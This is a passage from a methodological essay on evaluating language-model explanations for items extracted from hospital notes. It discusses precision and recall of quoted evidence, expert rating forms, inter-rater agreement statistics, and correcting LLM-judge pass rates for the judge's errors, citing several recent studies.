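|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 3 (the model's quotation) | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/18 = 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Sentences 2 to 4 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole note | 18/47 = 0.38 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 0.55 |

A model that marked the entire note would get almost the same F1 as one that picked out the rash exactly. If the evaluator counted sentences instead of words, marking everything would score higher, 0.60 to 0.50. An F1 score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can locate anything, especially in short notes.

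Models do mark too much text. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) used two collections of Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted exactly the text relevant to a query. They gave models six worked examples and asked them to extract the relevant passages from articles known to contain some. Llama-3.1-8B marked more than half of the article in 80.7% of cases (3,922 of 4,858) on the 2009 collection and in 69.6% on the 2010 collection.

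Over the 2009 articles, the model's recall was 0.71 and its precision 0.52. The recall is less impressive given that marking every article in full would have scored 1.0. The model also labeled whole articles relevant too often. It correctly rejected only 30% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highest.

GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model, did better on the same examples, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.81. When Saha and colleagues switched to examples with very short articles, its precision rose to 0.62 and its recall fell to 0.72. The worked examples in a prompt can therefore change how much a model marks. Both models were less precise when the relevant text was in several separate places. This is common in long hospital records, where the prescription and the reaction may be pages apart.

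Saha and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4.1-mini's output did not appear in the article. This was under 10 characters in 70% of cases and under 100 in 89%. They regard the problem as minor, which is fair for long encyclopedia articles, but in the hospital note, 100 characters would be two or three sentences.

An evaluator should report precision and recall separately, along with the share of the text the model marked and the scores it would have received for marking everything. Limiting the length of each quotation also helps, as long as the limit leaves room for sufficient evidence.

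### A study of reasons attached to extracted citations

The closest published parallel to the hospital table comes from tax law. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to process about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments. The model split each judgment into legal issues and listed the laws, cases and principles relevant to each issue. For references the judge discussed in depth, it also had to explain why the judge cited them.

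In one judgment, a new snail farm had bought a tractor and wanted to reclaim the VAT before it had sold any snails. The model extracted three Supreme Court decisions, and its stated reason for the citations was that the right to deduct VAT depends on whether the purchase serves the business, even before the business makes taxable sales.

An automatic filter checked that each extracted reference was in the judgment. It first searched for the text, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. If that failed, a parser converted the references in both texts to standard identifiers and compared them. If that also failed, the filter looked for the reference's number and then for its year within 100 characters. Principles of law rarely have numbers, so the filter kept them only if they matched the text and were on a list of 182 principles that the experts had drawn up.

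Two experts with PhDs in tax law tested the system on 50 judgments chosen at random. Both annotated the same 20, and each annotated another 15 alone. They listed the issues themselves before seeing the model's list, and did the same for the references, which made it harder for the model's answers to influence theirs.

Before filtering, 31 of the 264 references (11.7%) counted as invented. The filter removed 29 of these along with 7 valid references, leaving 2 invented ones among 228 (0.9%). Both were court decisions with the wrong court, and they passed because their number and year happened to match numbers in the judgment, just as "Day 8" passes an approximate match.

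The 11.7% represents 31 of the 264 references, and 20 of those 31 were supposed principles. Twelve of the 20 did appear in the judgment but were not recognized principles of law. The other 19 of the 31, about 7% of all references, were absent from the text.

It was much easier to ensure that the references existed than that they were relevant. After filtering, the experts considered only about 73% of the references relevant to the issue, though most of the others did appear in the judgment. The model found 70% of the relevant references on one expert's list and 81% of those on the other's. The experts' lists were almost identical for the judgments they shared, so disagreement between them can't explain much of the gap.

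The experts gave each reason a 1 if it matched the judge's use of the reference and a 0 if it didn't. Overall, 80.8% of the reasons passed. On the 49 reasons that both experts scored, one accepted 81.6% and the other 75.5%. The experts scored only the reasons the model wrote, so omitted reasons didn't lower its score. They also scored only a single run. When Piccioli and colleagues ran the model again with the same settings and compared the runs before filtering, 7 of the 63 issues found in both had no reference in common.

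Piccioli and colleagues call the 80.8% a "faithfulness" rate, but it measures grounding. The reasons explain why a judge cited a case, and an expert can check that by reading the judgment. Another model that wrote the same sentence about the same case would receive the same score, however it had chosen the case. The equivalent for the hospital note would be "the doctor stopped amoxicillin because of the rash", which may correctly explain the doctor's decision without explaining why the model extracted item A.

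### Quotation errors and wrong answers

The quality of a quotation might help a reader spot a wrong answer, even when the quotation reveals nothing about the model's decision. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models. They sampled 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence, and asked the models to quote evidence and then choose a label.

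The middle columns show how often a model returned no valid quotation. A reply with one real and one invented quotation would pass this test, so the rates may understate the errors. The last two columns compare GPT-4's evidence with the human markings. On three datasets, Gemini's reported average F1 is higher than its average precision and recall allow, so the table omits it.

| Dataset | No valid quotation, GPT-4 | No valid quotation, Gemini | Evidence F1, right answers | Evidence F1, wrong answers |
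|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack (abusive comments) | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 40.3% | 25.0% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The models quoted reliably on the three datasets with shorter texts and poorly on Evidence Inference, whose inputs are scientific articles. Length is a likely cause, but GPT-4's results don't isolate its effect, because Elbakian and Carton used a different version of the model for the two datasets with long inputs.

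Bad evidence tended to accompany wrong answers, most clearly on SciFact and WikiAttack. On HealthFC the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Part of the relation probably comes from how the data was annotated. WikiAttack has marked evidence only for abusive comments, so when a model wrongly calls a harmless comment abusive, nothing it quotes can match.

Elbakian and Carton also gave the models the human-marked evidence to see whether they would correct their mistakes. In 40 of GPT-4's 55 wrong answers on HealthFC, the model had found little of the marked evidence but answered correctly once it had it. In 46 of the 77 wrong answers on WikiAttack, the model had already found most of the marked evidence and still answered wrongly when given it. Checking the quotations would have caught many of the HealthFC errors but few of those 46. In the hospital note, a model could quote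 the sentence about the cough perfectly and still attribute the cough to amoxicillin.

Low recall doesn't always mean the model missed something important, either. On every dataset except WikiAttack, when GPT-4 found little of the marked evidence, it answered correctly both with that evidence supplied and with it deleted in 51% to 76% of cases. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the text contained other usable evidence, though the model could sometimes have guessed or known the answer. Experts who mark a hospital record should therefore mark every passage that is sufficient on its own. If "rash with amoxicillin" appears in both the daily notes and the discharge summary, a model that quotes only the summary shouldn't lose points for omitting the notes.

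### A perfect quotation may come after the choice

None of these checks can establish whether the model used the quoted passage or found it after choosing the item.

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't appear to solve this. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their test with pasted words on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the base model on the same question set.

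Even an F1 of 1.00 for item A would not show whether sentences 2 to 4 affected the extraction. An evaluator has to delete those sentences and rerun the model to find out.

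## Having experts rate explanations

Someone who knows about drug reactions needs to judge whether "Dry cough is a common side effect of this class of drug" is a good reason for extracting item B, because checking the item's quotation doesn't settle that. Experts differ, so it's better to ask more than one.

The evaluator chooses the experts, samples outputs, writes the rating forms, gives an example for each point on the scale, and tests the whole procedure on a few notes. The experts then rate the outputs independently before discussing their disagreements.

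### Choosing the experts

For hospital notes, suitable raters would be clinical pharmacists or doctors who regularly assess suspected drug reactions. Each explanation needs at least two raters, because with only one it's impossible to tell whether a low score reflects a bad reason or a strict rater. Raters can differ a good deal even after training together, as the experts who judged extracts about depression did.

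Raters should also have no stake in the result. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) had two language models decide which sections of a law applied to a court case and explain each decision. Only co-authors of the paper rated the explanations. Their scores may well be fair, but readers cannot check this.

Expert time is expensive. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, studied explanations of a program that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Their legal experts spent about an hour on each decision during training, and the annotation cost thousands of euros, although the main evaluation covered only ten cases. On a tight budget, having two experts rate the same fifty notes is better than having each rate a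 different fifty, because without overlapping ratings nobody can tell how far to trust either expert.

### Sampling right and wrong outputs

Pawar and colleagues rated explanations only where the model's prediction was correct, because they wanted to judge the explanations separately from the model's predictive skill. The explanations averaged between 1.71 and 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 2. But only 43% to 49% of the statutes that the models judged applicable really applied, so more than half of the explanations of why a statute applied were ineligible for the sample.

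Lawyers most need to know about explanations of wrong predictions. Pawar and colleagues suggest that users can discard a wrong prediction when its explanation makes no sense. This only works if explanations of wrong predictions look wrong, and we can't tell from the study's ratings whether they do. The sample did include explanations of why a statute did *not* apply. The hospital equivalent would be the model's reason for reporting no reaction to losartan.

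The CUBE dataset, introduced in *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), contains about 26,000 explanations, written by people and by six language models, of answers to multiple-choice questions on commonsense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. The researchers instead kept every explanation, whether or not the answer was right, and did not treat the human explanations as the standard for the others.

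If the model is usually right, a random sample will contain few mistakes, so the evaluator should deliberately include more of them and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the hospital model answers the drug-reaction question for 1,000 notes and gets 900 right. Experts rate the reasons for 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and accept 48 and 20 respectively. The raw acceptance rate is 68%, but right answers make up 90% of the model's output, so the estimate for all its reasons is

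0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 40% = 90.4%.

Evaluators should also report the 40% figure. It means that experts find the explanations good for two in five wrong answers, and those explanations can mislead users.

To evaluate explanations of individual items, the evaluator should sample whole notes and have experts rate every item extracted from them. Reading the note takes most of an expert's time anyway, and it is the only way to notice an item the model missed, such as the codeine. The sample should also include notes from which the model extracted nothing.

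### Writing separate forms for notes and items

Experts need different questions for the reason behind the model's answer and for the reason given for each item.

| What the expert records | Form for the whole note | Form for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading, before seeing the output | Does the note report a drug reaction? List every one. | – |
| Correctness | Is the model's answer right? | Does the note report this reaction to this drug? |
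| Accuracy | Is every statement in the reason true? | Is every statement in the reason true? |
| Support | Do the stated facts favour the answer? | Do the stated facts connect the drug to the reaction? |
| Sufficiency | Are they enough to justify the answer? | Are they enough to justify extracting the item? |
| Omissions | Which reactions on your list did the model miss? | – |

The distinction between support and sufficiency comes from Namazov and colleagues. Their raters first decided whether a set of extracted passages together favoured finding a violation, ignoring whether anything was missing. They then decided whether the passages contained more or less everything needed to infer the violation. Item A's quotation, for example, gives support but isn't sufficient on its own.

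Ratings of the parts of an explanation don't add up to a rating of the whole. In training, the legal experts also judged passages one at a time and found that 13 of 159 from one extraction technique and 8 of 170 from the other supported a violation. Namazov and colleagues then dropped these ratings from the main study, because a single passage conveyed very little about the outcome, while the full set could still be informative. In the hospital table, each reason is meant to justify its own item, so the evaluator can't drop the item ratings, but averaging them won't produce a score for the input-level explanation.

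Each question should cover only one property. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict hospital patients' outcomes, recruited five clinicians in internal and critical care medicine to rate the models' reasoning. The study sampled 25 cases for each of four tasks and used the explanations of the model that predicted best on that task. The clinicians scored three qualities from 1 to 5.

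| Prediction and input | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from measurements | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, from measurements | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death in hospital, from discharge notes | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, from discharge notes | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

Using three scales was worthwhile. For readmission from discharge notes, the explanations scored nearly 4 for reasoning and completeness but only 2.80 for accuracy and safety, a difference that a single average of about 3.3 would have hidden. But each scale still combines two properties. If a reason misstates a harmless laboratory value, or states every fact correctly but recommends something dangerous, a clinician can only record the fault as a low score for "accuracy and safety".

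### Anchoring the scale

Words such as "good" and "acceptable" mean different things to different raters, so each point on a rating scale needs an example. Pawar and colleagues gave one for each of their three scores. The example for a score of 2 explained that a state-run company had refused a woman a job because of her sex, and that the article in question forbids such discrimination. The example for 1 stated only that the events were a special case of what the article prohibits. The example for 0 stated that the right to a fair trial covers only criminal charges, when the article also mentions civil rights.

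The same scale for the hospital note might look like this:

| Score | Reason for answering "yes" | Reason for item A |
|---|---|---|
| 2: true and specific to the note | "A rash appeared two days after the patient started amoxicillin and cleared after the drug stopped." | "The rash appeared two days after the first dose and cleared after the drug stopped." |
| 1: true but generic | "The patient reacted badly to a medicine." | "Rash is a common side effect of amoxicillin." |
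| 0: false or irrelevant | "The patient began coughing after taking amoxicillin." | "Hives appeared within an hour of the first dose." |

Under these anchors, item B's reason scores 1. It is correct pharmacology, but it uses nothing from the note.

A simpler option is to ask a series of yes/no questions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues did this in their Rubrik rubric because they thought a valid graded scale for explanations would need much more research. Evaluators first state the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation. They then check that it names a choice and gives a reason, and judge its grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. If it passes, they look for evidence and judge whether it is plausible. Finally, if the explanation tries to persuade, they check that it takes a clear stance. Every criterion comes with an acceptable and an unacceptable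 example. For plausibility, the acceptable example says that Jack picks the cheese because the text mentions that he likes mozzarella in the morning. The unacceptable one says that he picks it because the person explaining is also called Jack and loves cheese for breakfast.

The order of those checks affects the results. An explanation that fails any of the six early criteria is a "bad commentary", and the evaluator stops without examining its evidence. Bad commentaries were uncommon, but wordiness was the fault in about 97% of those from open models and 99% of those from closed models. A wordy explanation with excellent evidence therefore gets the same verdict as an incoherent one. The hospital's experts should answer every question about every reason, even after finding a fault, so that the evaluator can decide later which faults matter.

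### Piloting the forms

Four legal experts developed the forms for the human rights study. They labeled three decisions independently, met to discuss their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process in three more rounds of four, two and three decisions. They spent much of the discussion on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. They settled on a low threshold for single passages, counting any that gives some support. They also decided that raters should take a passage at face value but could look up who a pronoun refers to.

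A pilot for the hospital note would raise similar questions, such as whether to accept the background knowledge in item B's reason. Some pharmacists will say that vomiting after codeine is an expected side effect and doesn't belong in a list of drug reactions. It takes much less work to discover this on ten notes than on two hundred.

The main sample should not include pilot notes, because the experts have already discussed them. If the guidelines change after the main rating begins, someone needs to re-rate the notes rated before the change.

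### Whether raters should see the correct answer

Zhu and colleagues showed their clinicians the patient's record, the model's reasoning and prediction, and the actual outcome. The clinicians also marked any errors on a checklist. They reported factual errors in 17 of 60 cases where the model predicted an event that did not occur, and in none of 39 correct predictions.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that factual errors cause the false alarms. That may be true, but clinicians who knew that a prediction was wrong may also have searched the record harder for a mistake. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because every rater knew the outcome. Zhu and colleagues also describe flawed logic as characteristic of missed events, but their sample contained only one missed event.

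A right answer could also raise the score of its explanation because raters fill in missing reasons themselves. A rater who has read the hospital note already knows that amoxicillin probably caused the rash. They may accept "The drug caused a rash" without noticing that it gives no reason, because they remember the timing and the recovery from the note and credit the model with them.

Hiding the outcome from raters makes sense when a model predicts the future. A patient may go home with every sign of a full recovery and return a week later after a car accident. A model that predicted no readmission was wrong, but its reasoning may have been sound, and a clinician who doesn't know about the accident can judge that reasoning more fairly.

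For extraction, hiding the answer key achieves less, because a competent rater can work out the answer from the note. It is better to have experts list the reactions themselves before they see the model's output, as the two tax lawyers did with legal issues, and then rate the model's reasons. The evaluator can reveal the key at the end and let experts revise their scores, but should save both sets. If accuracy scores for wrong items fall sharply after experts see the key, the experts either missed something in the note or let the key sway them, and those cases are worth reading.

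The evaluator can also test directly whether experts accept bad reasons because the extracted items are correct. For example, the evaluator could alter the reason for Item B, a correct extraction, to state falsely that the cough cleared after the drug was stopped. If experts accept several such altered reasons, their approval of the genuine ones means little. The evaluator should tell the experts beforehand that the sample contains some altered reasons, and should leave those out of the quality scores.

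Raters shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an explanation, or which model it was. Removing names may not be enough to hide this. In sample documents from the human rights study, the passages extracted by software are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, while those chosen by a lawyer have normal capitals and spacing, so a rater could probably have told them apart at a glance.

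### Rating independently and settling disagreements

Each expert should work alone and see the notes in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones. The evaluator has to plan which experts rate which notes and publish the plan. Zhu and colleagues report that each of the five clinicians rated 20 cases from a pool of 100. Those 100 ratings are just enough to cover every case once, but measuring agreement requires at least two people to rate the same case. They do report agreement, so either some ratings overlapped or a figure in the description must be wrong, and a reader can't tell how many shared cases the agreement figures are based on.

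Experts can settle disagreements by discussion, or a third expert can decide. The final score belongs in a new column beside the original scores. Agreement measured after the experts have talked will be close to 100%, and it doesn't show how consistently someone else could apply the form.

Averaging the raters' scores avoids the discussion but loses information. Pawar and colleagues used the mean of two raters' scores, so an explanation that one rater considered satisfactory and the other unacceptable gets 1, the same as an explanation that both found generic. For item B, such a split might mean that one pharmacist accepts background knowledge and the other doesn't. The hospital needs to settle that question, but a score of 1 wouldn't show that the pharmacists disagreed.

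### Measuring agreement

Suppose a pharmacist and a doctor each accept or reject the same 100 item-level reasons.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist accepts | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Pharmacist rejects | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 reasons. But two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the reasons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

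κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own acceptance rates but chose at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. Here

p_e = 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.836

κ = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27.

Chance alone would produce 83.6% agreement, so the experts' 88% was only 4.4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 16.4. If they had disagreed on the same 12 reasons but had both accepted 44 of the others and both rejected the remaining 44, agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76.

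Pawar and colleagues had this problem. Their raters gave the same score to 83.7% of explanations, yet kappa was 0.31, so chance agreement was about 76%. Most of the scores were 2, and they argue that kappa is misleading when one score is so common.

The objection is only partly right. At least one expert rejected 15 of the reasons in the table, and the experts agreed on only 3 of those. A low kappa is therefore a real concern if the hospital wants to use the ratings to identify bad reasons. A lopsided sample also doesn't always produce a low value. When the legal experts judged single passages, they found 92% of those from one technique and 95% of those from the other unsupportive, but their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.73 and 0.53 respectively.

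Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. If q is the average acceptance rate of the two raters, then p_e = 2q(1 − q), which becomes small when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Here q is 0.91, so

p_e = 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164

AC1 = (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.86.

This shows that the experts' verdicts on this set of reasons are mostly repeatable, and that kappa is low largely because they rejected so few. But AC1 can rise when an expert is careless. Suppose the doctor accepts all 100 reasons without reading them, while the pharmacist's verdicts stay the same. Agreement rises to 92% and AC1 to 0.91, while kappa falls to 0. A report should therefore print the four counts alongside both statistics, so that readers can see that the experts seldom agree about which reasons are bad.

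Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The two experts disagree on 12% of reasons. Their 200 verdicts include 18 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 16.5% of the time. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, which is 1 − 0.12/0.165, or 0.27. Alpha is as sensitive to lopsided verdicts as kappa, but it works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and can count a disagreement between 0 and 2 as more serious than one between 1 and 2.

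On graded scales, it matters whether an agreement statistic accounts for how far apart the ratings are. Zhu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters but treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Their values ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 across the twelve combinations of task and scale. The lowest was for reasoning and completeness, on a task where the average score was 4.14. Clinicians may have differed only over whether explanations deserved a 4 or a 5, which would be a minor problem, but Fleiss' kappa can't distinguish that from larger disagreements.

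Some rubrics need their own measure of agreement. The one Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed for Rubrik penalizes disagreements according to how far apart the two ratings are in the hierarchy of explanation types. Two human evaluators rated 920 explanations, and their agreement averaged 0.86 on the types and 0.878 on the individual criteria. These figures aren't comparable with kappa values, because the scales are different.

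### Computing intervals from whole notes

Any acceptance rate or agreement statistic needs a margin of error. A common way to estimate one is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. This is done a few thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is reported. The important choice is which unit to resample.

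Suppose the 100 reasons came from 20 notes with five items each. The doctor rejected 10 reasons, all from two notes in which the model had misread an abbreviation. In effect, the doctor rated 20 notes and rejected the reasons in two of them.

| Unit drawn | Doctor's acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single reasons | 90% | 84% to 95% |
| Whole notes | 90% | 75% to 100% |

Drawing single reasons treats the 10 rejections as 10 independent errors, when they came from only two misread abbreviations. A different set of 20 notes could easily have contained none, or five. This example is extreme, since the reasons in a real note won't all succeed or fail together. To draw whole notes instead, the evaluator samples 20 notes with replacement and takes every item and both experts' ratings from each. The same samples can be used to calculate an interval for kappa.

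The human rights study's sample was too small to settle how well language models agree with an expert. Namazov and colleagues had an expert and three open models (Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma-2-27B) judge the same 30 sets of passages for support and sufficiency. Llama's sufficiency ratings matched the expert's best, with a kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71), so the real agreement could be anywhere from almost none to quite good. On support, Llama's kappa was 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60). The 30 sets also came from only ten cases, so these intervals are too narrow if they treat the sets as independent.

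Showing Llama four of the expert's judgements as examples didn't help. Its kappa fell to 0.30 on sufficiency and 0.12 on support, though the intervals are wide enough that the drop could be chance. When the examples used a polished version of the expert's comments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. Agreement between model judges may therefore reflect shared mistakes.

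These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But only one expert rated those 30 sets, so we don't know how closely a second lawyer would have agreed with the expert, which makes it hard to say what score to expect from a model.

### What expert approval establishes

If experts accept a reason, they found it accurate, sufficient or clear by the stated criteria. That may be most of what matters to a pharmacist who audits records. Expert approval can't show that the reason is faithful, and some rubrics deliberately leave faithfulness out. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues excluded fidelity and transparency because they concern a model's inner workings, and they state that their rubric doesn't test whether an explanation is true.

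Namazov and colleagues studied a classifier, an older type of language model that outputs a prediction and writes no explanation. In their main evaluation, two techniques extracted passages meant to account for the classifier's predictions in ten cases. A lawyer, Expert A, separately chose passages from the same cases, having read the facts and knowing that the Court had found a violation. Expert B then rated all three sets for each case, seeing only the passages.

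Expert A's passages were far more sufficient than the software's. They were long and coherent and kept the events in order. But Expert A chose them without reference to the classifier. If someone presented them as the classifier's reasons, a lawyer would find the explanation convincing even though it had no connection to how the classifier reached its prediction.

An expert's rejection is no better than approval as a test of faithfulness. Expert B found that nine of the ten sets from one technique, and seven of the ten from the other, neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. Many passages were scraps such as "stated that, based", and Expert B described one set as random words. Yet the technique with seven failures did well on automatic tests. Removing its passages reduced the classifier's confidence much more than removing random ones did (0.78 versus 0.45 on a normalized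 scale). Another automatic test ranked the techniques differently, so the evidence that those passages are faithful isn't conclusive. Expert B's verdict alone doesn't establish whether the scraps misrepresent the classifier or the classifier really does predict violations from them.

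## Using a language model to rate explanations

Two experts can rate the reasons from fifty notes, but not from every note written at a hospital in a year. A language model can fill in the same form for all of them. This is worth doing when there are far more explanations than experts can read, or when an evaluator needs new ratings after each revision of a prompt. With only fifty notes, it saves the experts no work, because they would have to rate about that many anyway to find out how often the model is wrong.

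### Checking the judge against each expert

In an early test, *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five crowd workers rated each explanation on eight criteria, and four language models then did the same task. When one of the larger models replaced a randomly chosen worker, agreement among the raters stayed about the same or rose slightly on most criteria.

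The models matched the majority verdict better on some criteria than on others. The best rank correlation was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, but 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information. Averaged over the criteria, two people plus a model had a correlation of 0.83 with the full panel's verdicts, compared with 0.89 for three people. That comparison favours people, since their votes helped decide the majority. Brassard and colleagues recommended using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

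The hospital's evaluator should compare the judge with the pharmacist and the doctor separately, as well as with their agreed verdict. Comparing it only with their average would hide whether it always agreed with the same expert, for instance on whether background knowledge is acceptable. If the judge agrees with each expert about as often as they agree with each other, it is rating much as another expert would. But the two experts in the earlier example had a kappa of only 0.27, so a judge that matched this would still agree only weakly with each of them.

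The evaluator should split the expert-rated notes into two sets, choose the judge's model and prompt on the first, and measure its errors on the second. Otherwise the prompt may do well only because it suits the notes used to choose it. The experts' form is a good starting point for the prompt, since most models in *ACORN* did best with a word-for-word copy of the human guidelines. The evaluator should check the judge separately on input-level and item-level explanations because their forms contain different questions.

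The judge also needs a separate check on explanations of wrong outputs. Suppose the experts reject 30 item-level reasons and the judge rejects 15 of them. It may have caught 10 of the 12 bad reasons for correct items but only 5 of the 18 for wrong items, which are the ones the hospital most needs to catch. If the model then began to make more extraction errors, the judge would miss a larger share of bad reasons, even if the judge stayed the same.

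### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 2,000 item-level reasons. On the second set of expert-rated notes, it accepted 97% of the good reasons (its sensitivity) and rejected 50% of the bad ones (its specificity). If θ is the true share of good reasons, the judge's pass rate should be

0.90 = 0.97 × θ + 0.50 × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

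θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.47, or about 85%.

With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than about 94% of the reasons are good, and too low when more are. It also understates changes. If it fell to 80% the following month, the corrected share of good reasons would fall from 85% to 64%.

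The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. Suppose they were estimated from 200 randomly drawn reasons, of which the experts accepted 170 and rejected 30. The table compares several ways to estimate the share of the 2,000 reasons that are good, assuming the reasons are independent.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 90% | 89% to 91% |
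| Corrected pass rate | 85% | 77% to 93% |
| The experts' 200 ratings alone | 85% | 80% to 90% |
| Experts' ratings adjusted by the judge (PPI++) | 85% | 81% to 89% |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the right answer. The corrected rate is less precise than the experts' ratings alone, even though it also uses the judge's 2,000 verdicts. PPI++ makes better use of those verdicts. It starts with the share of reasons the experts accepted and adds λ × (judge's pass rate on the new reasons − its pass rate on the expert-rated ones), with λ chosen to reduce the variance (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). In this example λ is about 0.6, and the judge's verdicts improve precision as much as roughly 80 extra expert ratings would.

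The first correction is more useful when the mix of good and bad reasons changes. If next month's notes are harder and the pass rate falls to 80%, PPI++ with the old expert ratings would estimate 79% instead of 64%. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased after such a shift if the error rates are accurate and the judge's chance of passing a reason depends only on whether the reason is good or bad. Under this assumption, nothing about the notes, the drugs or the writing style can make a bad reason easier to pass. The assumption is strong, and the judge that missed most bad reasons for wrong items would violate it.

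The correction also treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so it can't fix a mistake that the experts share. Its interval should come from resampling whole notes, as with the experts' ratings, but the expert-rated set and the new set should be resampled separately.

Using one set of error rates to compare two models is even riskier. Suppose a second hospital model writes more fluent reasons, but only 80% of them are good. If the judge passes 97% of the good reasons and rejects only 30% of the bad ones, it passes 0.97 × 80% + 0.70 × 20%, or 91.6%, of all the reasons. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 88.5%, so the second model appears better than the first when it is worse.

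Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, for judges of exam answers rather than explanations. He measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the rates. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same error rates for both models there led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model.

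Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the J values, all with intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that doesn't prove that sharing the error rates is safe. The hospital should measure the error rates again after any change to the judge, the model that produces the explanations, or either one's prompt.

### What published checks of judges leave out

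*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) used a judge to compare models' explanations with those of expert curators. The curators read papers about genetic variants and assign codes for the type and strength of the evidence that a variant causes disease. The models did the same task and explained their choices. When a model chose the right code, the judge decided whether its explanation cited the same evidence as the curator's and reached the same conclusion.

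GPT-4o's explanations matched the curators' in 48.6% of cases without worked examples and 70.4% with thirty. o4-mini's match rate rose from 65.7% to 68.3%. Queen and colleagues suggest that the examples may have taught the models to write in the curators' style, which would make a match more likely even if the models hadn't become better at reading the papers. A model may also offer a valid interpretation that the curator didn't give, so a non-match isn't always a mistake.

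To check the judge, the researchers and a medical trainee reviewed 40 explanations, all for correct codes. They left out neutral verdicts and those they were uncertain about, which probably removed the hardest cases. The judge accepted every true match but rejected only 45% of the non-matches. It did worse on both when shown the full paper. The researchers tried three judge prompts on this same set and kept the best, so these figures may overstate the judge's accuracy.

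Correcting for those error rates would lower GPT-4o's 70.4% to (0.704 + 0.45 − 1) / 0.45, or 34%, and its 48.6% to −14%, which is impossible. A judge that accepts 55% of non-matches should pass at least about 55% of explanations even if none match. Evidently, either the error rates from the reviewed set don't hold for the full set, or the reviewed set was too small to measure them, so neither the raw nor the corrected percentages are good estimates of how often the models agree with the curators.

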